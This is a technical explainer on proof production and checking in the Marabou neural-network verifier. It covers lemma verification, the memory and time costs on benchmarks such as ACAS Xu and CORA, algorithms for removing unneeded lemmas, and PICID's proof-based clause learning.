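The 2025 theorem does not cover lemmas. In the version of the algorithm that Desmartin and colleagues print, each node has a list of bound lemmas, but the function never uses it. They also wrote code to check lemmas but left proving it sound for future work. None of the 456 test proofs contained lemmas.

The native C++ checker verifies lemmas. Isac and colleagues specify this check in their description of the algorithm, and their 2025 measurements support this, since the checker became much faster after they removed unneeded lemmas from the proofs.

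The 2024 Imandra version verifies lemmas too, using the proof by contradiction described earlier. To prove b1 ≥ 1 in the running example, it adds the assumption 1 − b1 > 0 and computes

(−x1 + x2 + b1) + (x1 − 2) + (1 − x2) + (1 − b1) = 0.

In any solution, the first bracket would be 0, the next two would be at least 0, and the last would be positive. Their sum would then be positive, but it is 0, so the assumption is false. If the lemma claimed b1 ≥ 1.5, the sum would be 0.5, and the checker would reject the lemma.

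| Checker | Arithmetic | Bound lemmas | What the team proved about the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| C++, 2022 | floating point | checks the vector and the rule | nothing |
| Imandra, 2023, complete mode | exact | checks the vector and the rule | basic linear algebra |
| Imandra, 2023, partial mode | exact | accepts them unchecked | basic linear algebra |
| Imandra, 2024 | exact | checks the vector and the rule | the leaf test, the splits and each rule separately |
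| Imandra, 2025 | exact | the proved algorithm ignores them | the whole algorithm, without lemmas |

So three of the checkers can verify lemmas in full, but none has a proof that its whole algorithm is correct. An informal version of that proof looks short. If every solution lies within the current bounds, the vector proves the causing bound, and the rule is sound, then every solution also lies within the bounds after the lemma, and the induction can continue. A formal version would also have to show that the code applies the lemmas in order and updates the right entry each time.

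The proved checker does not support proofs of ReLU lemmas, so its users currently have to run Marabou without them and will often need more case splits. Desmartin and colleagues regard ReLU lemmas as key to solving larger queries.

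## How much time and memory does proof production take?

In a 2022 test on 180 ACAS Xu queries, Isac and colleagues found that producing proofs made Marabou 5.7% slower on average on the 113 UNSAT queries. But in later measurements on the same networks, many queries ran out of memory before Marabou could finish a proof.

### What the 5.7% measures

The 5.7% overhead comes from updating vectors and recording the proof tree during the search. Isac and colleagues appear to have switched off the unsupported bound propagation components in ordinary Marabou too. If so, the comparison leaves out the time a user loses by switching them off.

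As an invented example, suppose the full solver takes 100 seconds on a query, the reduced solver takes 300, and the reduced solver with proofs takes 317. Proof production then adds 5.7% to the reduced solver's time, but the user waits more than three times as long as with the full solver. The real slowdown depends on the query. Preprocessing doesn't contribute to this slowdown, because it ran as usual before proof production started.

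Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025) write in *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* that proofs take up a lot of memory and force a verifier to run without some of its optimisations. The 5.7% figure includes neither the memory use nor the effect of losing those optimisations. The 2022 experiment measured correctness, solving time and checking time, but not memory.

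Isac and colleagues write that checking was shorter than solving "by a factor of 66.5%" on average, which is ambiguous. For a query that takes 100 seconds to solve, this could mean that checking takes 33.5 seconds (66.5% less) or 66.5 seconds (66.5% as long). If the percent sign is a slip, it could mean 1.5 seconds, but that fits badly with their description of the checking time as "non-negligible". Under all three readings, checking was faster than solving on average for these queries.

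### Proof sizes and memory failures in 2025

For their work on shrinking proofs, Isac and colleagues measured Marabou's unshrunk proofs on six benchmarks in November 2025. Each run used one CPU. Queries from the two benchmarks with larger networks, ACAS Xu and CORA, were allowed 16 GB of memory and five hours each, and queries from the others were allowed 2 GB and two and a half hours.

The CORA benchmark consists of image classifiers and shares its name with one of the verifiers in the competition. Cersyve contains networks used to certify the safety of control systems, and SafeNLP tests whether small changes to a sentence alter a text classifier's output. MaxLeaky, the network with max pooling and LeakyReLU, classifies wines.

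| Benchmark | Nonlinear neurons | Average vectors per proof | Average solving time (s) | Average checking time (s) | Queries out of memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 300 | 302,021 | 266 | 66 | 57 of 180 |
| Cersyve | 65 to 198 | 163,592 | 87 | 14 | 1 of 12 |
| CORA | 1,750 | 49,202 | 1,278 | 1,633 | 0 of 189 |
| MaxLeaky | 112 | 55,343 | 61 | 2.7 | 1 of 177 |
| robot navigation | 32 | 25,550 | 0.55 | 0.32 | 0 of 2,340 |
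| SafeNLP | 128 | 55,067 | 15 | 5.9 | 272 of 1,080 |

Some of the vectors are for leaves and the others are for lemmas. On ACAS Xu, Isac and colleagues could discard four fifths of the vectors as unneeded. A proof needs all its leaves, so at least four fifths of the vectors belong to lemmas.

Memory is the main obstacle on ACAS Xu, where nearly a third of the queries ran out of memory and none ran out of time. On SafeNLP, a quarter of the queries ran out of memory, although each network has only one hidden layer of 128 neurons. On CORA, no query ran out of memory, but 81 of the 189 ran out of time.

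SAT queries can also run out of memory. The solver builds a proof as it searches, because the query might turn out to be UNSAT, and discards the partial proof if it finds a counterexample. In the robot navigation benchmark, 2,126 of the 2,340 queries are SAT, so the solver discards most of the proofs it starts.

One way to avoid the waste is to solve the query first without proofs, and run it again with proofs only if the answer is UNSAT. Elboher and colleagues use this order in an algorithm they have designed but not yet implemented. The first run can also use any verifier, with all its optimisations on. But each UNSAT query then needs two runs. Since the bookkeeping overhead is only 5.7%, the second run takes more time than it saves unless most queries are SAT or the first run is much faster.

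### The averages leave out the hardest queries

The times and proof sizes in the table cover only queries that Marabou solved both with and without the new methods for shrinking proofs. For ACAS Xu, these are 82 UNSAT and 39 SAT queries. The table excludes the 57 queries that ran out of memory, which probably include the largest proofs. The average of 302,021 vectors is therefore likely well below the average for all UNSAT queries.

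In a later run, such a selection lowered Marabou's average time by more than a third. The 2026 version of *PICID* includes results for Marabou's native proof production on 180 ACAS Xu queries. Marabou solved 87 UNSAT queries in an average of 592 seconds, but averaged 366 seconds on the 82 of them that every tool in the comparison solved. The other five must have averaged about 72 minutes.

The solving-time column also includes SAT queries, which the checking-time column leaves out. This makes little difference on MaxLeaky, where 99 of the 111 queries in the average are UNSAT, but it makes the ratio of the two columns almost meaningless for robot navigation. On CORA all 104 queries are UNSAT, so the columns are directly comparable.

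### Why checking can take longer than solving

On those 104 CORA queries, checking took 28% longer than solving, even though the checker does no searching. The solver gets a new bound from a single tableau row, whereas the checker starts again from the original matrix for every vector. The checker also has to work through any lemmas that the solver stored but the proof never uses.

Checking a vector takes about 33 milliseconds on average on CORA and 0.22 milliseconds on ACAS Xu, a factor of 150. The size of the matrix explains part of this difference. An ACAS Xu tableau with auxiliary variables has about 14,000 non-zero entries. The CORA network has 784 inputs, seven layers of 250 ReLUs and ten outputs, which gives about 580,000, or 41 times as many. The CORA vectors may also combine more rows, which would add to the checking time if, as Isac and colleagues suspect, it depends on how many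 entries of a lemma's vector are non-zero.

The native checker could probably be much faster. Even if each of the 49,202 vectors used every row, a program that skipped the zeros in the matrix would need about 29 billion multiplications for an average CORA proof. A single processor core can do that in about a minute, compared with the measured 27 minutes. This rough calculation suggests that the checker spends much of its time storing and reading data.

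Slow checking may also explain some of the 81 CORA timeouts. When Isac and colleagues shortened the proofs, Marabou solved more CORA queries within five hours. They attribute this mainly to faster checking, which makes sense only if the time limit covered checking as well as solving. The solver may therefore have finished some of the queries that timed out.

### Comparing the experiments

Three experiments have now measured native proof production on 180 ACAS Xu queries, with different results.

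| | 2022 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory limit | not given | 16 GB | 32 GB |
| Time limit | not given | 5 hours | 90 minutes |
| SAT answers | not given | 41 | 40 |
| UNSAT answers | 113 | 82 | 87 |

The 2022 machines may have had more memory, and by 2025 Marabou was using the encoding with an auxiliary variable for each ReLU, which doubles the length of each vector. The drop from 113 UNSAT answers to 82 therefore doesn't show that Marabou got worse. Between 2025 and 2026, the memory limit doubled and the time limit shrank to less than a third, but the number of solved queries hardly changed. A user with both 32 GB and five hours might solve more queries than either experiment did.

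The trade-off is the same on SafeNLP. With 2 GB and two and a half hours, Marabou solved 599 SAT and 196 UNSAT queries. With 32 GB and half an hour, it solved 577 SAT and 209 UNSAT. The extra memory yielded only 13 more UNSAT answers because time had become the limit.

Small changes to the program can also shift the timings by more than this overhead. In 2025, Isac and colleagues tested a version of Marabou that had the new data structures for shrinking proofs but didn't shrink anything. It produced as many vectors as the old version, but its solving times changed by −7.4% to +1.2%, depending on the benchmark. Checking became 30% faster on ACAS Xu and 32% slower on SafeNLP. The 5.7% overhead from one experiment therefore suggests that bookkeeping takes little time, but the exact figure may not hold for another version or machine.

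All these numbers are for Marabou's own proof format. Writing the proof in a standard format takes additional time.

### An estimate of the storage

A rough estimate helps explain the memory failures. An ACAS Xu query has 300 ReLUs, and in the newer encoding it has 605 rows and 910 variables. The estimate assumes that the solver stores every number, including zeros, in eight bytes.

- **Current vectors.** The solver keeps two vectors of 605 numbers for each variable, 1,101,100 numbers in all. This takes about 8.8 MB.
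- **One lemma.** A lemma's vector has 605 numbers and takes about 4.8 kB. The bound and the variable's name add only a few bytes.
- **A whole proof.** The average proof has 302,021 vectors, or about 183 million numbers. This takes about 1.5 GB.

The same calculation gives the following sizes for other queries. The running example has a tree with three leaves, and the others use the average number of vectors from 2025.

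| Query | Rows | Variables | Current vectors | One vector | Whole proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| running example | 5 | 9 | 720 bytes | 40 bytes | 120 bytes |
| SafeNLP | 258 | 416 | 1.7 MB | 2.1 kB | 0.11 GB |
| ACAS Xu | 605 | 910 | 8.8 MB | 4.8 kB | 1.5 GB |
| CORA | 3,510 | 6,044 | 339 MB | 28 kB | 1.4 GB |

The current vectors stay within the O(n·m) limit given earlier. Even if the solver copied all of them at every split, the copies for an ACAS Xu query would take only 0.88 GB on a path with 100 splits. The proof, however, grows with every lemma and every leaf. When Isac and colleagues deleted unneeded lemmas during the search, most of the ACAS Xu memory failures disappeared, so the stored proof had probably filled the memory.

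By this estimate, 16 GB can hold about 3.3 million ACAS Xu vectors, 11 times as many as in the average proof. Either the failed queries had much larger proofs than the successful ones, or Marabou uses considerably more memory per vector than estimated. The estimate of memory per vector would instead be too high if Marabou stored only the non-zero entries. Each stored entry would then take about 12 bytes for its value and position, so this would save memory whenever fewer than two thirds of the entries are non-zero.

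### Why nobody can promise a small proof

A better storage format can make each vector smaller, but the number of vectors can still grow exponentially. If a solver has to split on k ReLUs along every path, the tree has 2^k leaves. At 4.8 kB per leaf, a full tree over 22 of the 300 ReLUs in an ACAS Xu network takes about 20 GB, even without lemmas. Bound tightening usually prevents such trees, but it can't always.

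It fails for the following family of queries. The network has an odd number n of inputs xᵢ, each between 0 and 1, which must add up to n/2. It has one hidden layer, with bᵢ = 2·xᵢ − 1 and fᵢ = ReLU(bᵢ), and its output y is the sum of all the fᵢ. The query is whether y can be at least n/2.

A person can see that y can't reach n/2. For an input between 0 and 1, fᵢ is at most xᵢ, and the two are equal only when xᵢ is 0 or 1. Since the inputs add up to n/2, y can reach n/2 only if every input is 0 or 1. But then their sum would be a whole number, which n/2 is not.

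This argument isn't available in a tree of ReLU splits. Before any split, the linear part has the solution in which every xᵢ is 0.5 and every fᵢ is 1. It still has a solution as long as fewer than (n − 1)/2 ReLUs on the path are active and fewer than (n − 1)/2 are inactive. The bound rules don't help, because the linear part still allows each undecided input to be 0 or 1. So every leaf is at least (n − 1)/2 splits below the root, and the tree has at least 2^((n − 1)/2) leaves, whatever the order of the splits. With 51 ReLUs, this is more than 33 million leaves, or about 28 GB of vectors.

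This family has a short proof in ordinary mathematics, so a different proof format could handle it. But another limit applies to every format. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has evidence of polynomial size that a program can check in polynomial time, and coNP is the class in which every "no" has such evidence. Deciding whether a verification query is SAT is NP-complete, so a program can efficiently translate any problem in NP into a verification query.

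Suppose some format gave every UNSAT query a polynomial-size proof that a checker could verify in polynomial time. The translation turns the "no" answers of any NP problem into UNSAT queries, so those answers would have short proofs too. Every problem in NP would then also be in coNP. Swapping "yes" and "no" gives the reverse, so NP would equal coNP.

Most complexity theorists expect that NP and coNP are not equal. Isac and colleagues point out that if they were equal, a proof format that always allows short proofs would exist, though there might still be no fast way to find those proofs.

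The limit applies to the worst case, so particular queries can still have tiny proofs, as the running example does. Better formats are also possible. One with a rule for sums of whole numbers could prove the family above in a few lines. But unless NP = coNP, the shortest proofs of some other queries in that format would still grow faster than any polynomial in the size of the query.

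## How are unneeded lemmas removed from a proof?

Marabou stores a vector for each lemma long before it finds a contradiction whose proof might use that lemma. It overwrites the vectors for bounds that come from tableau rows, but it can't overwrite a lemma's vector, because later vectors treat the lemma's bound as a ground bound. The checker therefore needs the lemma's own proof, even if the solver has since found a tighter bound for the same variable.

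The running example shows the waste on a small scale. Suppose the solver works forwards from the inputs, using the original three rows, and records every bound it can infer through a ReLU:

| Lemma | Vector | Causing bound | Derived bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | b1 ≥ 1 | f1 ≥ 1 |
| 2 | (1, 0, 0) | b1 ≤ 4 | f1 ≤ 4 |
| 3 | (0, 1, 0) | b2 ≤ −2 | f2 ≤ 0 |

The vector (0, 0, 1) then closes the root with f2 − y ≤ −0.25. Only lemma 3 is necessary.

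In their 2025 paper on proof minimization, Isac and colleagues give three algorithms for finding unneeded lemmas. All three keep every leaf and leave every vector unchanged. They run each time the solver closes a leaf, so the proof shrinks during the search.

### Dependency analysis

Checking a vector w uses at most one bound of each variable, the upper or the lower, depending on the sign of its coefficient in wᵀ·A·V. The solver stores, with every bound, the lemma or split that produced it, so it can look up which lemmas a vector relies on:

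1. Compute the combination for the leaf's vector.
2. For each variable with a positive coefficient, find the lemma that set its upper bound, if there is one. For each variable with a negative coefficient, do the same with its lower bound.
3. Mark these lemmas as needed.
4. Repeat the procedure with the vector of each marked lemma.

The recursion stops when every remaining bound comes from the query or a split. In the example, the leaf's combination f2 − y uses the upper bound of f2 from lemma 3 and the lower bound of y from the query. Lemma 3's vector proves b2 = −2·f1 ≤ −2 from the lower bound of f1, which comes from lemma 1. Lemma 1 uses only the input ranges. Lemma 2 remains unmarked, so the solver can delete it.

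The chronological numbering of the lemmas prevents this recursion from becoming circular. Lemma k may rely on an upper bound that a later lemma has tightened, and that later lemma may depend on lemma k. The analysis therefore looks up the bound as it was when the solver learned lemma k. Each lemma also has a flag so that the solver analyses it at most once, however many vectors use it.

The solver has to keep an unmarked lemma while a leaf the solver hasn't reached might still need it. Once the solver has closed the whole subtree below the lemma's node, no remaining leaf can use the lemma, so the solver can delete it if it is still unmarked. Lemmas at the root therefore stay in memory until the end of the search, even if no leaf needs them.

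### Greedy minimization

Dependency analysis kept lemma 1, although the proof works without it. A vector often proves more than the proof needs, and the surplus can make some of its lemmas unnecessary.

For a leaf, let Δ be the largest value of wᵀ·A·V within the current bounds. The vector's slack is the distance from this negative number to zero. Dropping a lemma puts a looser bound back in its place, which raises the largest value. Isac and colleagues call the size of this effect the lemma's contribution. For an upper bound on a variable x with coefficient c > 0, it is

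cont = c · (u(x) − u_input(x)),

where u(x) is the current bound and u_input(x) is the bound in the original query. For a lower bound with c < 0, they give

cont = c · (l_input(x) − l(x)).

They describe both quantities as never positive, but the second is never negative because it is the product of two factors that are zero or less. This error doesn't affect their algorithm, which uses absolute values.

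Their worked case is the network with y = f2 + 2·f3 and the requirement y ≤ −1. The leaf's vector gives

−f1 + b3 − 2·f2 − 4·f3 + 2·y ≤ −2,

so the slack is 2. This uses the bound b3 ≤ 0, which comes from a lemma, while the original bound was b3 ≤ 1. The contribution is 1 · (0 − 1) = −1, or 1 in absolute value. Without the lemma, the largest value rises from −2 to −1, which is still negative, so the lemma can go. Dependency analysis has already removed the solver's only other lemma, f2 ≤ 0, and the proof is now a single vector.

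When a vector uses several lemmas, the algorithm sorts them by contribution, from smallest to largest. It drops them in that order as long as the total contribution of the dropped lemmas fits within the slack. This leaves the fewest possible lemmas for that vector, because any k lemmas contribute at least as much in total as the k smallest. If the k smallest don't fit, no other k lemmas will.

The same method works for a lemma's vector. The slack is the gap between the bound the lemma needs and the bound its vector reaches. In the running example, the ReLU rule behind lemma 3 needs only b2 ≤ 0, but the vector reaches b2 ≤ −2, so the slack is 2. Lemma 1 raised the lower bound of f1 from 0 to 1, and f1 has coefficient −2, so lemma 1 also contributes 2. Dropping it leaves b2 ≤ 0, which is still enough. This works only if the solver records b2 ≤ 0 as the causing bound. If it records b2 ≤ −2,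 as in the table above, there is no slack and lemma 1 stays. Lemma 3 has to stay in either case because it contributes 20 at the leaf, where the slack is 0.25.

When the running total equals the slack, as it does here, dropping a lemma is safe in the proof of another lemma but not at a leaf. As printed, the algorithm drops a lemma whenever the running total is at most the slack. Suppose the solver had recorded f1 ≥ 1 at the root, split on both ReLUs anyway, and closed the both-active leaf with row 2 alone. The combination −2·f1 − b2 is at most −2, and the lemma contributes exactly 2. Dropping the lemma raises the maximum to 0, which is not a contradiction, so the checker would reject the leaf. The test at leaves needs a strict inequality. Exact ties are probably rare with trained weights.

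Minimization also uses up slack that would otherwise absorb rounding errors. For example, it may raise a leaf's largest value from −2 to −0.001, so that a small error in the vector matters more. The experiments show no sign of harm from this. The only ACAS Xu query with a certification failure also gave trouble without minimization.

The formula can overestimate what a lemma contributes, because it always measures the change from the original query's bounds. Suppose a split has set b ≤ 0 and a lemma then tightens this to b ≤ −2. Dropping the lemma would only return the bound to 0, but the formula measures the change from the original upper bound, say 20. The solver may therefore keep a lemma that it could have dropped, but it never drops too many.

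### Minimizing across the whole tree

Using the fewest lemmas for each vector does not necessarily give the smallest proof, because lemmas can depend on other lemmas. Suppose a leaf has slack 2 and relies on two lemmas. Lemma P contributes 1 and depends on no other lemmas. Lemma Q contributes 1.5 and depends on ten lemmas that nothing else uses. The greedy algorithm drops P first, which leaves too little slack to drop Q. The proof therefore keeps Q and its ten dependencies, whereas dropping Q would have left only P.

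The global variant changes the order to avoid this. It first runs the dependency analysis to count all the lemmas that each lemma in a vector depends on, directly or indirectly. It then tries to drop lemmas in order from highest count to lowest, using the contributions to break ties. If a lemma doesn't fit within the slack, the algorithm skips it and tries the next one. In the example, it drops Q and keeps P.

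The result is minimal, meaning the algorithm can't drop any more lemmas, but it may not be the smallest possible. A lemma with many dependencies and a contribution of 1.9 could use up slack that would have been enough to drop three lemmas contributing 0.5 each. The counts can also overstate how many lemmas are removed by dropping Q, since another leaf might need some of the lemmas behind it. And because the algorithm runs whenever a leaf closes, it has no information about leaves the solver hasn't reached yet.

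Both minimization algorithms skip lemmas that another vector already needs, since these must stay in the proof anyway. Isac and colleagues illustrate this with a vector that has slack 1 and uses two lemmas with contributions 0.5 and 0.6, the first of which another vector needs. Skipping the first lemma leaves enough slack to remove the second. A greedy algorithm that didn't skip it could use half the slack on it and have too little left to remove the second.

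All this takes only arithmetic on vectors the solver already has. Linear programming has an older notion of a minimal contradictory set of constraints, called an irreducible infeasible system, but methods for finding one typically call a linear programming solver many times.

### How much smaller the proofs become

Isac and colleagues ran the three algorithms on the six benchmarks from the previous section, with the same time and memory limits. The table shows the change from Marabou's unshrunk proofs, again averaged over the queries that every version solved.

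| Benchmark | Size, dependency analysis only | Size, greedy | Size, global | Checking time, greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | −80.4% | −82.5% | −82.4% | −88.3% |
| Cersyve | −62.9% | −68.6% | −68.5% | −81.0% |
| CORA | −69.1% | −82.1% | −76.5% | −83.7% |
| MaxLeaky | −23.7% | −37.0% | −37.0% | −29.2% |
| robot navigation | −53.1% | −68.6% | −68.6% | −65.6% |
| SafeNLP | −68.9% | −81.6% | −81.7% | −83.7% |

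On ACAS Xu, the greedy version cut the average proof from 302,021 vectors to 52,890 and the checking time from 66.4 to 7.8 seconds. Dependency analysis accounted for most of the reduction on every benchmark, so most of the discarded lemmas were ones that no retained vector used. The reported figures show that dependency analysis shrinks proofs by a factor of about five at best, although Isac and colleagues conclude that it does so by an order of magnitude on several benchmarks.

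The global variant produced proofs less than 1% smaller than the greedy algorithm's on MaxLeaky and SafeNLP. Its proofs were larger on the other four benchmarks, including 31% larger on CORA.

The result on MaxLeaky, the network with max pooling and LeakyReLU, is much weaker, and Isac and colleagues don't explain why. Leaves may make up more of these proofs, and no algorithm here can remove a leaf. Or the solver's lemmas for max pooling may be useful more often.

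Checking time did not always fall in proportion to proof size. Isac and colleagues suspect that their methods tend to keep lemmas with sparser vectors, which are faster to check. This explanation fits the Cersyve results well. On ACAS Xu, most of the difference seems to come from the new data structures, which made checking 30% faster even without any analysis. Compared with the version that used only these data structures, the greedy algorithm reduced checking time by 83%, almost the same as the reduction in proof size.

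### What the analysis costs the solver

The analysis makes the solver do extra work, though by how much depends on the benchmark. These are the changes in average solving time, again relative to the original Marabou:

| Benchmark | Dependency analysis only | Greedy | Global |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | +12.8% | +10.7% | +8.4% |
| Cersyve | +11.4% | +6.9% | +20.2% |
| CORA | −1.2% | +23.9% | +10.0% |
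| MaxLeaky | −3.0% | −1.9% | −1.4% |
| robot navigation | +3.6% | +5.4% | +7.3% |
| SafeNLP | +0.3% | +1.7% | +8.1% |

The text of the paper gives an overhead of 5% to 24% for the greedy algorithm and 7% to 20% for the global one. These figures come from a table in which the full ranges are −1.9% to +23.9% and −1.4% to +20.2%. Both ranges in the text leave out MaxLeaky, where solving became slightly faster, and the greedy range also leaves out SafeNLP. In the abstract, Isac and colleagues report 7% to 20% for their "best-performing algorithm", which matches the global algorithm, although the greedy one gave smaller proofs on four of the six benchmarks.

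The speed-up on MaxLeaky comes from the new data structures. Compared with the version that has these structures but performs no analysis, the greedy algorithm slowed the solver on every benchmark, by 5% to 29%, and the global algorithm slowed it by 7% to 23%.

Greedy minimization can also save time, since the recursion no longer has to analyse the lemmas it drops. It was faster than dependency analysis alone on ACAS Xu and Cersyve, but 25% slower on CORA. The paper doesn't explain the slowdown.

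A user who wants a checked answer has to wait for both solving and checking. On the 104 CORA queries, all UNSAT, the two together took 2,911 seconds on average with the original proofs, 1,849 with the greedy algorithm, which produced the smallest proofs, and 1,719 with dependency analysis alone. On ACAS Xu, solving takes most of the time, and the greedy algorithm reduced the combined time over the 121 queries by only about 4%.

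### Memory failures and timeouts

Smaller proofs also let Marabou finish some queries on which it had run out of memory. The outcomes on the 180 ACAS Xu queries were as follows.

| Version | SAT | UNSAT | Out of time | Out of memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| original | 41 | 82 | 0 | 57 |
| dependency analysis only | 44 | 107 | 29 | 0 |
| greedy | 44 | 104 | 21 | 11 |
| global | 44 | 96 | 20 | 20 |

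Dependency analysis eliminated all 57 memory failures, but 29 of those queries then reached the five-hour limit. The other 28 gave 25 new UNSAT answers and three new SAT answers. The two minimization algorithms did worse here, even though their proofs were smaller on the queries that all versions solved. The paper doesn't discuss this. The algorithms may need extra memory for bookkeeping, or may reach parts of the search that use a lot of memory at different times.

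On SafeNLP, the greedy algorithm lowered the number of memory failures from 272 to 208. Of the 64 queries that no longer ran out of memory, 23 returned UNSAT and 41 timed out. The average proof shrank by 82%, yet about three quarters of the failures remained. The proofs of the failed queries may be much larger than average, or something other than the proof may fill the 2 GB of memory.

On CORA, which had no memory failures, the greedy algorithm reduced timeouts from 81 to 67 and raised the number of UNSAT answers from 107 to 122. On MaxLeaky, memory failures rose from one to between three and five, and each new version solved one to three fewer queries. Isac and colleagues attribute this to the extra information the solver must store with each lemma, which the modest reduction in proof size didn't offset. The algorithms didn't change the number of solved queries on the other two benchmarks.

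Isac and colleagues think more lemmas could be removed. Their algorithms take each vector as given, but a different vector for the same leaf may need fewer lemmas. They also suggest dropping lemmas with dense vectors first, since these tend to depend on more lemmas. *PICID* already reuses the analysis to work out which case splits a contradiction depends on.

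## Can the proofs guide the search and be checked by standard tools?

The dependency analysis starts from a leaf's vector and works back until every bound comes from the query or a case split. The splits it reaches don't matter for deleting lemmas, but they can guide the search. A contradiction that needs only two of the twenty splits above it will recur in every other branch that makes the same two choices, so a solver that records those two can skip those branches. PICID, a verifier that Isac, Refaeli, Wu, Barrett and Katz built on Marabou, uses proofs in this way. It also writes them in Alethe, a standard proof format for SMT solvers, so that existing checkers can read them.

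PICID takes its search method from SAT solvers, programs that decide whether a formula over true-or-false variables can be made true. The formula is a list of clauses, each of which requires at least one of its literals (a variable or its negation) to hold. The solver guesses a value for one variable, works out which other values the clauses now force, and guesses again. When it reaches a contradiction, it uses conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL) to trace the contradiction back to the choices that caused it and add a clause that forbids this combination. The solver then jumps back to the point where the new clause first has an effect, which may be many guesses earlier.

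A ReLU phase takes one of two values, like a Boolean variable, so other verifiers had already tried clause learning. *DeepCDCL* (Liu, Yang et al., 2024) reported large speed-ups on most of its ACAS Xu and MNIST tests. According to *PICID*, earlier verifiers either learned naive clauses or called a linear programming solver again to shorten them, and PICID is the first to read its clauses directly from UNSAT proofs.

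The first version of the paper, posted in March 2025, focused on clause learning and left parallel solving to future work. The 2026 versions added Alethe proofs and parallel workers. The FMCAD 2026 programme lists the talk for 17 September. FMCAD's peer-reviewed papers appear in the *Proceedings of the 26th Conference on Formal Methods in Computer-Aided Design*.

### From a leaf's vector to a clause

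PICID gives each ReLU one true-or-false variable. In the running example, p1 means that the first ReLU is active, and p2 means that the second is. The negations, ¬p1 and ¬p2, each mean that the corresponding ReLU is inactive.

On the leaf where both are active, the vector (−2, 1, 0, 2, 0) gives −2·x1 + 2·x2 − b2 − 2·a1, which is at most −2. The four bounds behind this number have different origins:

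| Bound | Origin |
|---|---|
| x1 ≥ 2 | query |
| x2 ≤ 1 | query |
| a1 ≥ 0 | query |
| b2 ≥ 0 | second ReLU active |

Only one bound comes from a split, so the solver learns the clause ¬p2, which means the second ReLU is never active. A naive method would forbid the whole path with the clause ¬p1 ∨ ¬p2 (at least one of the two ReLUs is inactive).

A network with n ReLUs has 2^n combinations of phases, and a clause with d literals excludes 2^(n − d) of them. If a contradiction 20 splits deep relies on only five of those splits, a clause made from those five excludes 2^15 = 32,768 times as many combinations as the leaf does.

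PICID's algorithm is a variant of Isac and colleagues' proof minimization. Whenever the analysis reaches a bound that comes from a phase choice, the algorithm adds the opposite literal to the clause, even if only a lemma's vector uses that bound. In the earlier example with a third neuron, the lemma f3 ≤ 0 holds only where the first ReLU is inactive. If a leaf uses this lemma, its clause must include p1, even though the leaf's vector doesn't involve the first ReLU.

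Dropping an unneeded lemma can therefore shorten a clause as well as a proof. Rounding can add literals to a clause. Suppose the solver had computed the leaf's vector as (−2, 1, 0, 2.001, 0). The largest value would be −1.98, so the vector would still be a valid proof, but b1 would no longer cancel. Its coefficient would be −0.001, so the proof would use its lower bound of 0, which comes from the first split. Unless the solver ignores such tiny terms, it would learn the weaker clause ¬p1 ∨ ¬p2.

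Clause learning doesn't help with every hard query. In the family described earlier, where an odd number n of inputs add up to n/2, the solver must decide at least (n − 1)/2 ReLUs to reach a contradiction. Every learned clause therefore has at least that many literals and excludes at most one in 2^((n − 1)/2) combinations of ReLU phases. Together the clauses must exclude every combination, so the solver still needs at least 2^((n − 1)/2) clauses, the same lower bound as for the number of leaves in a search tree.

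### How the SAT solver and Marabou divide the work

In PICID, CaDiCaL, a widely used open-source SAT solver, handles the phases and clauses, while Marabou handles the equations, bounds and lemmas. A bound such as f1 ≥ 1 has no Boolean variable, so CaDiCaL does not track it. A general-purpose SMT solver would assign a Boolean variable to every linear constraint in the formula.

The two programs communicate through IPASIR-UP, a standard interface for connecting a SAT solver to another reasoning program. CaDiCaL notifies Marabou when it assigns a phase, starts a new level of guesses or backtracks. It also calls Marabou to ask for three kinds of information:

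- **Decisions.** Marabou can suggest which ReLU to split on next.
- **Propagations.** Marabou can report a phase that its bounds have already fixed. If CaDiCaL needs a reason for it, Marabou supplies a clause.
- **Conflicts.** If Marabou finds a contradiction, it returns the clause it learned from the proof.

Here is the exchange for the running example, supposing that Marabou makes its decisions before it has tightened any bounds:

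1. CaDiCaL asks for a decision, and Marabou suggests p1. CaDiCaL makes the first ReLU active, and Marabou sets b1 ≥ 0 and a1 ≤ 0. The linear part still has a solution.
2. Marabou suggests p2 and sets b2 ≥ 0 and a2 ≤ 0. It finds a contradiction and returns the clause ¬p2.
3. The new clause doesn't depend on p1, so CaDiCaL undoes both decisions. It sets p2 to false, and Marabou sets b2 ≤ 0 and f2 ≤ 0.
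4. Row 3 now gives f2 − y ≤ −0.25. The only bound from a phase is f2 ≤ 0, so Marabou returns the clause p2.
5. CaDiCaL now has the clauses p2 and ¬p2, which can't both hold, and reports UNSAT.

The original search tree had three leaves, and this search closes only two. It never considers the case where the first ReLU is inactive.

A propagation has the same kind of proof as a conflict. Row 1 implies that b1 is at least 1, so Marabou could report p1 without a decision. The reason clause would be p1 alone, and its proof is the vector (−1, 0, 0, 0, 0), which gives a contradiction if the first ReLU is assumed inactive.

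When CaDiCaL backtracks, PICID's data structures restore the earlier bounds and lemmas automatically, much as those in Marabou and cvc5 do.

### What clause learning gained in 2025

The 2025 version compares several ways of learning clauses on a set of small queries. Marabou without clause learning took an average of 8.29 seconds per UNSAT query. The average fell to 3.18 seconds with trivial clauses, 3.09 with a method that used the optimiser Gurobi, and 2.34 with clauses from proofs. Most of the improvement appeared even with trivial clauses. If these forbid only the path to the closed leaf, they exclude little that ordinary backtracking would not, and part of the gain probably comes from other changes in the new search.

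Every version with clause learning solved all 180 ACAS Xu queries, while plain Marabou solved 175. The table gives average times in seconds over the queries that every version solved.

| Version | SAT | UNSAT |
|---|---|---|
| Marabou without clause learning | 1,114 | 8,432 |
| clauses from proofs | 541 | 3,246 |
| the same, with further clause shortening | 540 | 3,540 |
| the same, with VSIDS | 506 | 3,222 |
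| the same, with restarts | 521 | 2,927 |
| the same, with VSIDS and restarts | 465 | 2,806 |

Combining Marabou's own splitting rule with VSIDS, a rule from SAT solving that prefers to split on variables from recent conflicts, helped the solver. Restarts, which abandon the current path but keep the learned clauses, also helped. Shortening the clauses further with an algorithm called QuickXplain made the solver 9% slower on UNSAT queries. Shorter clauses exclude more of the search, but here finding them took more time than they saved.

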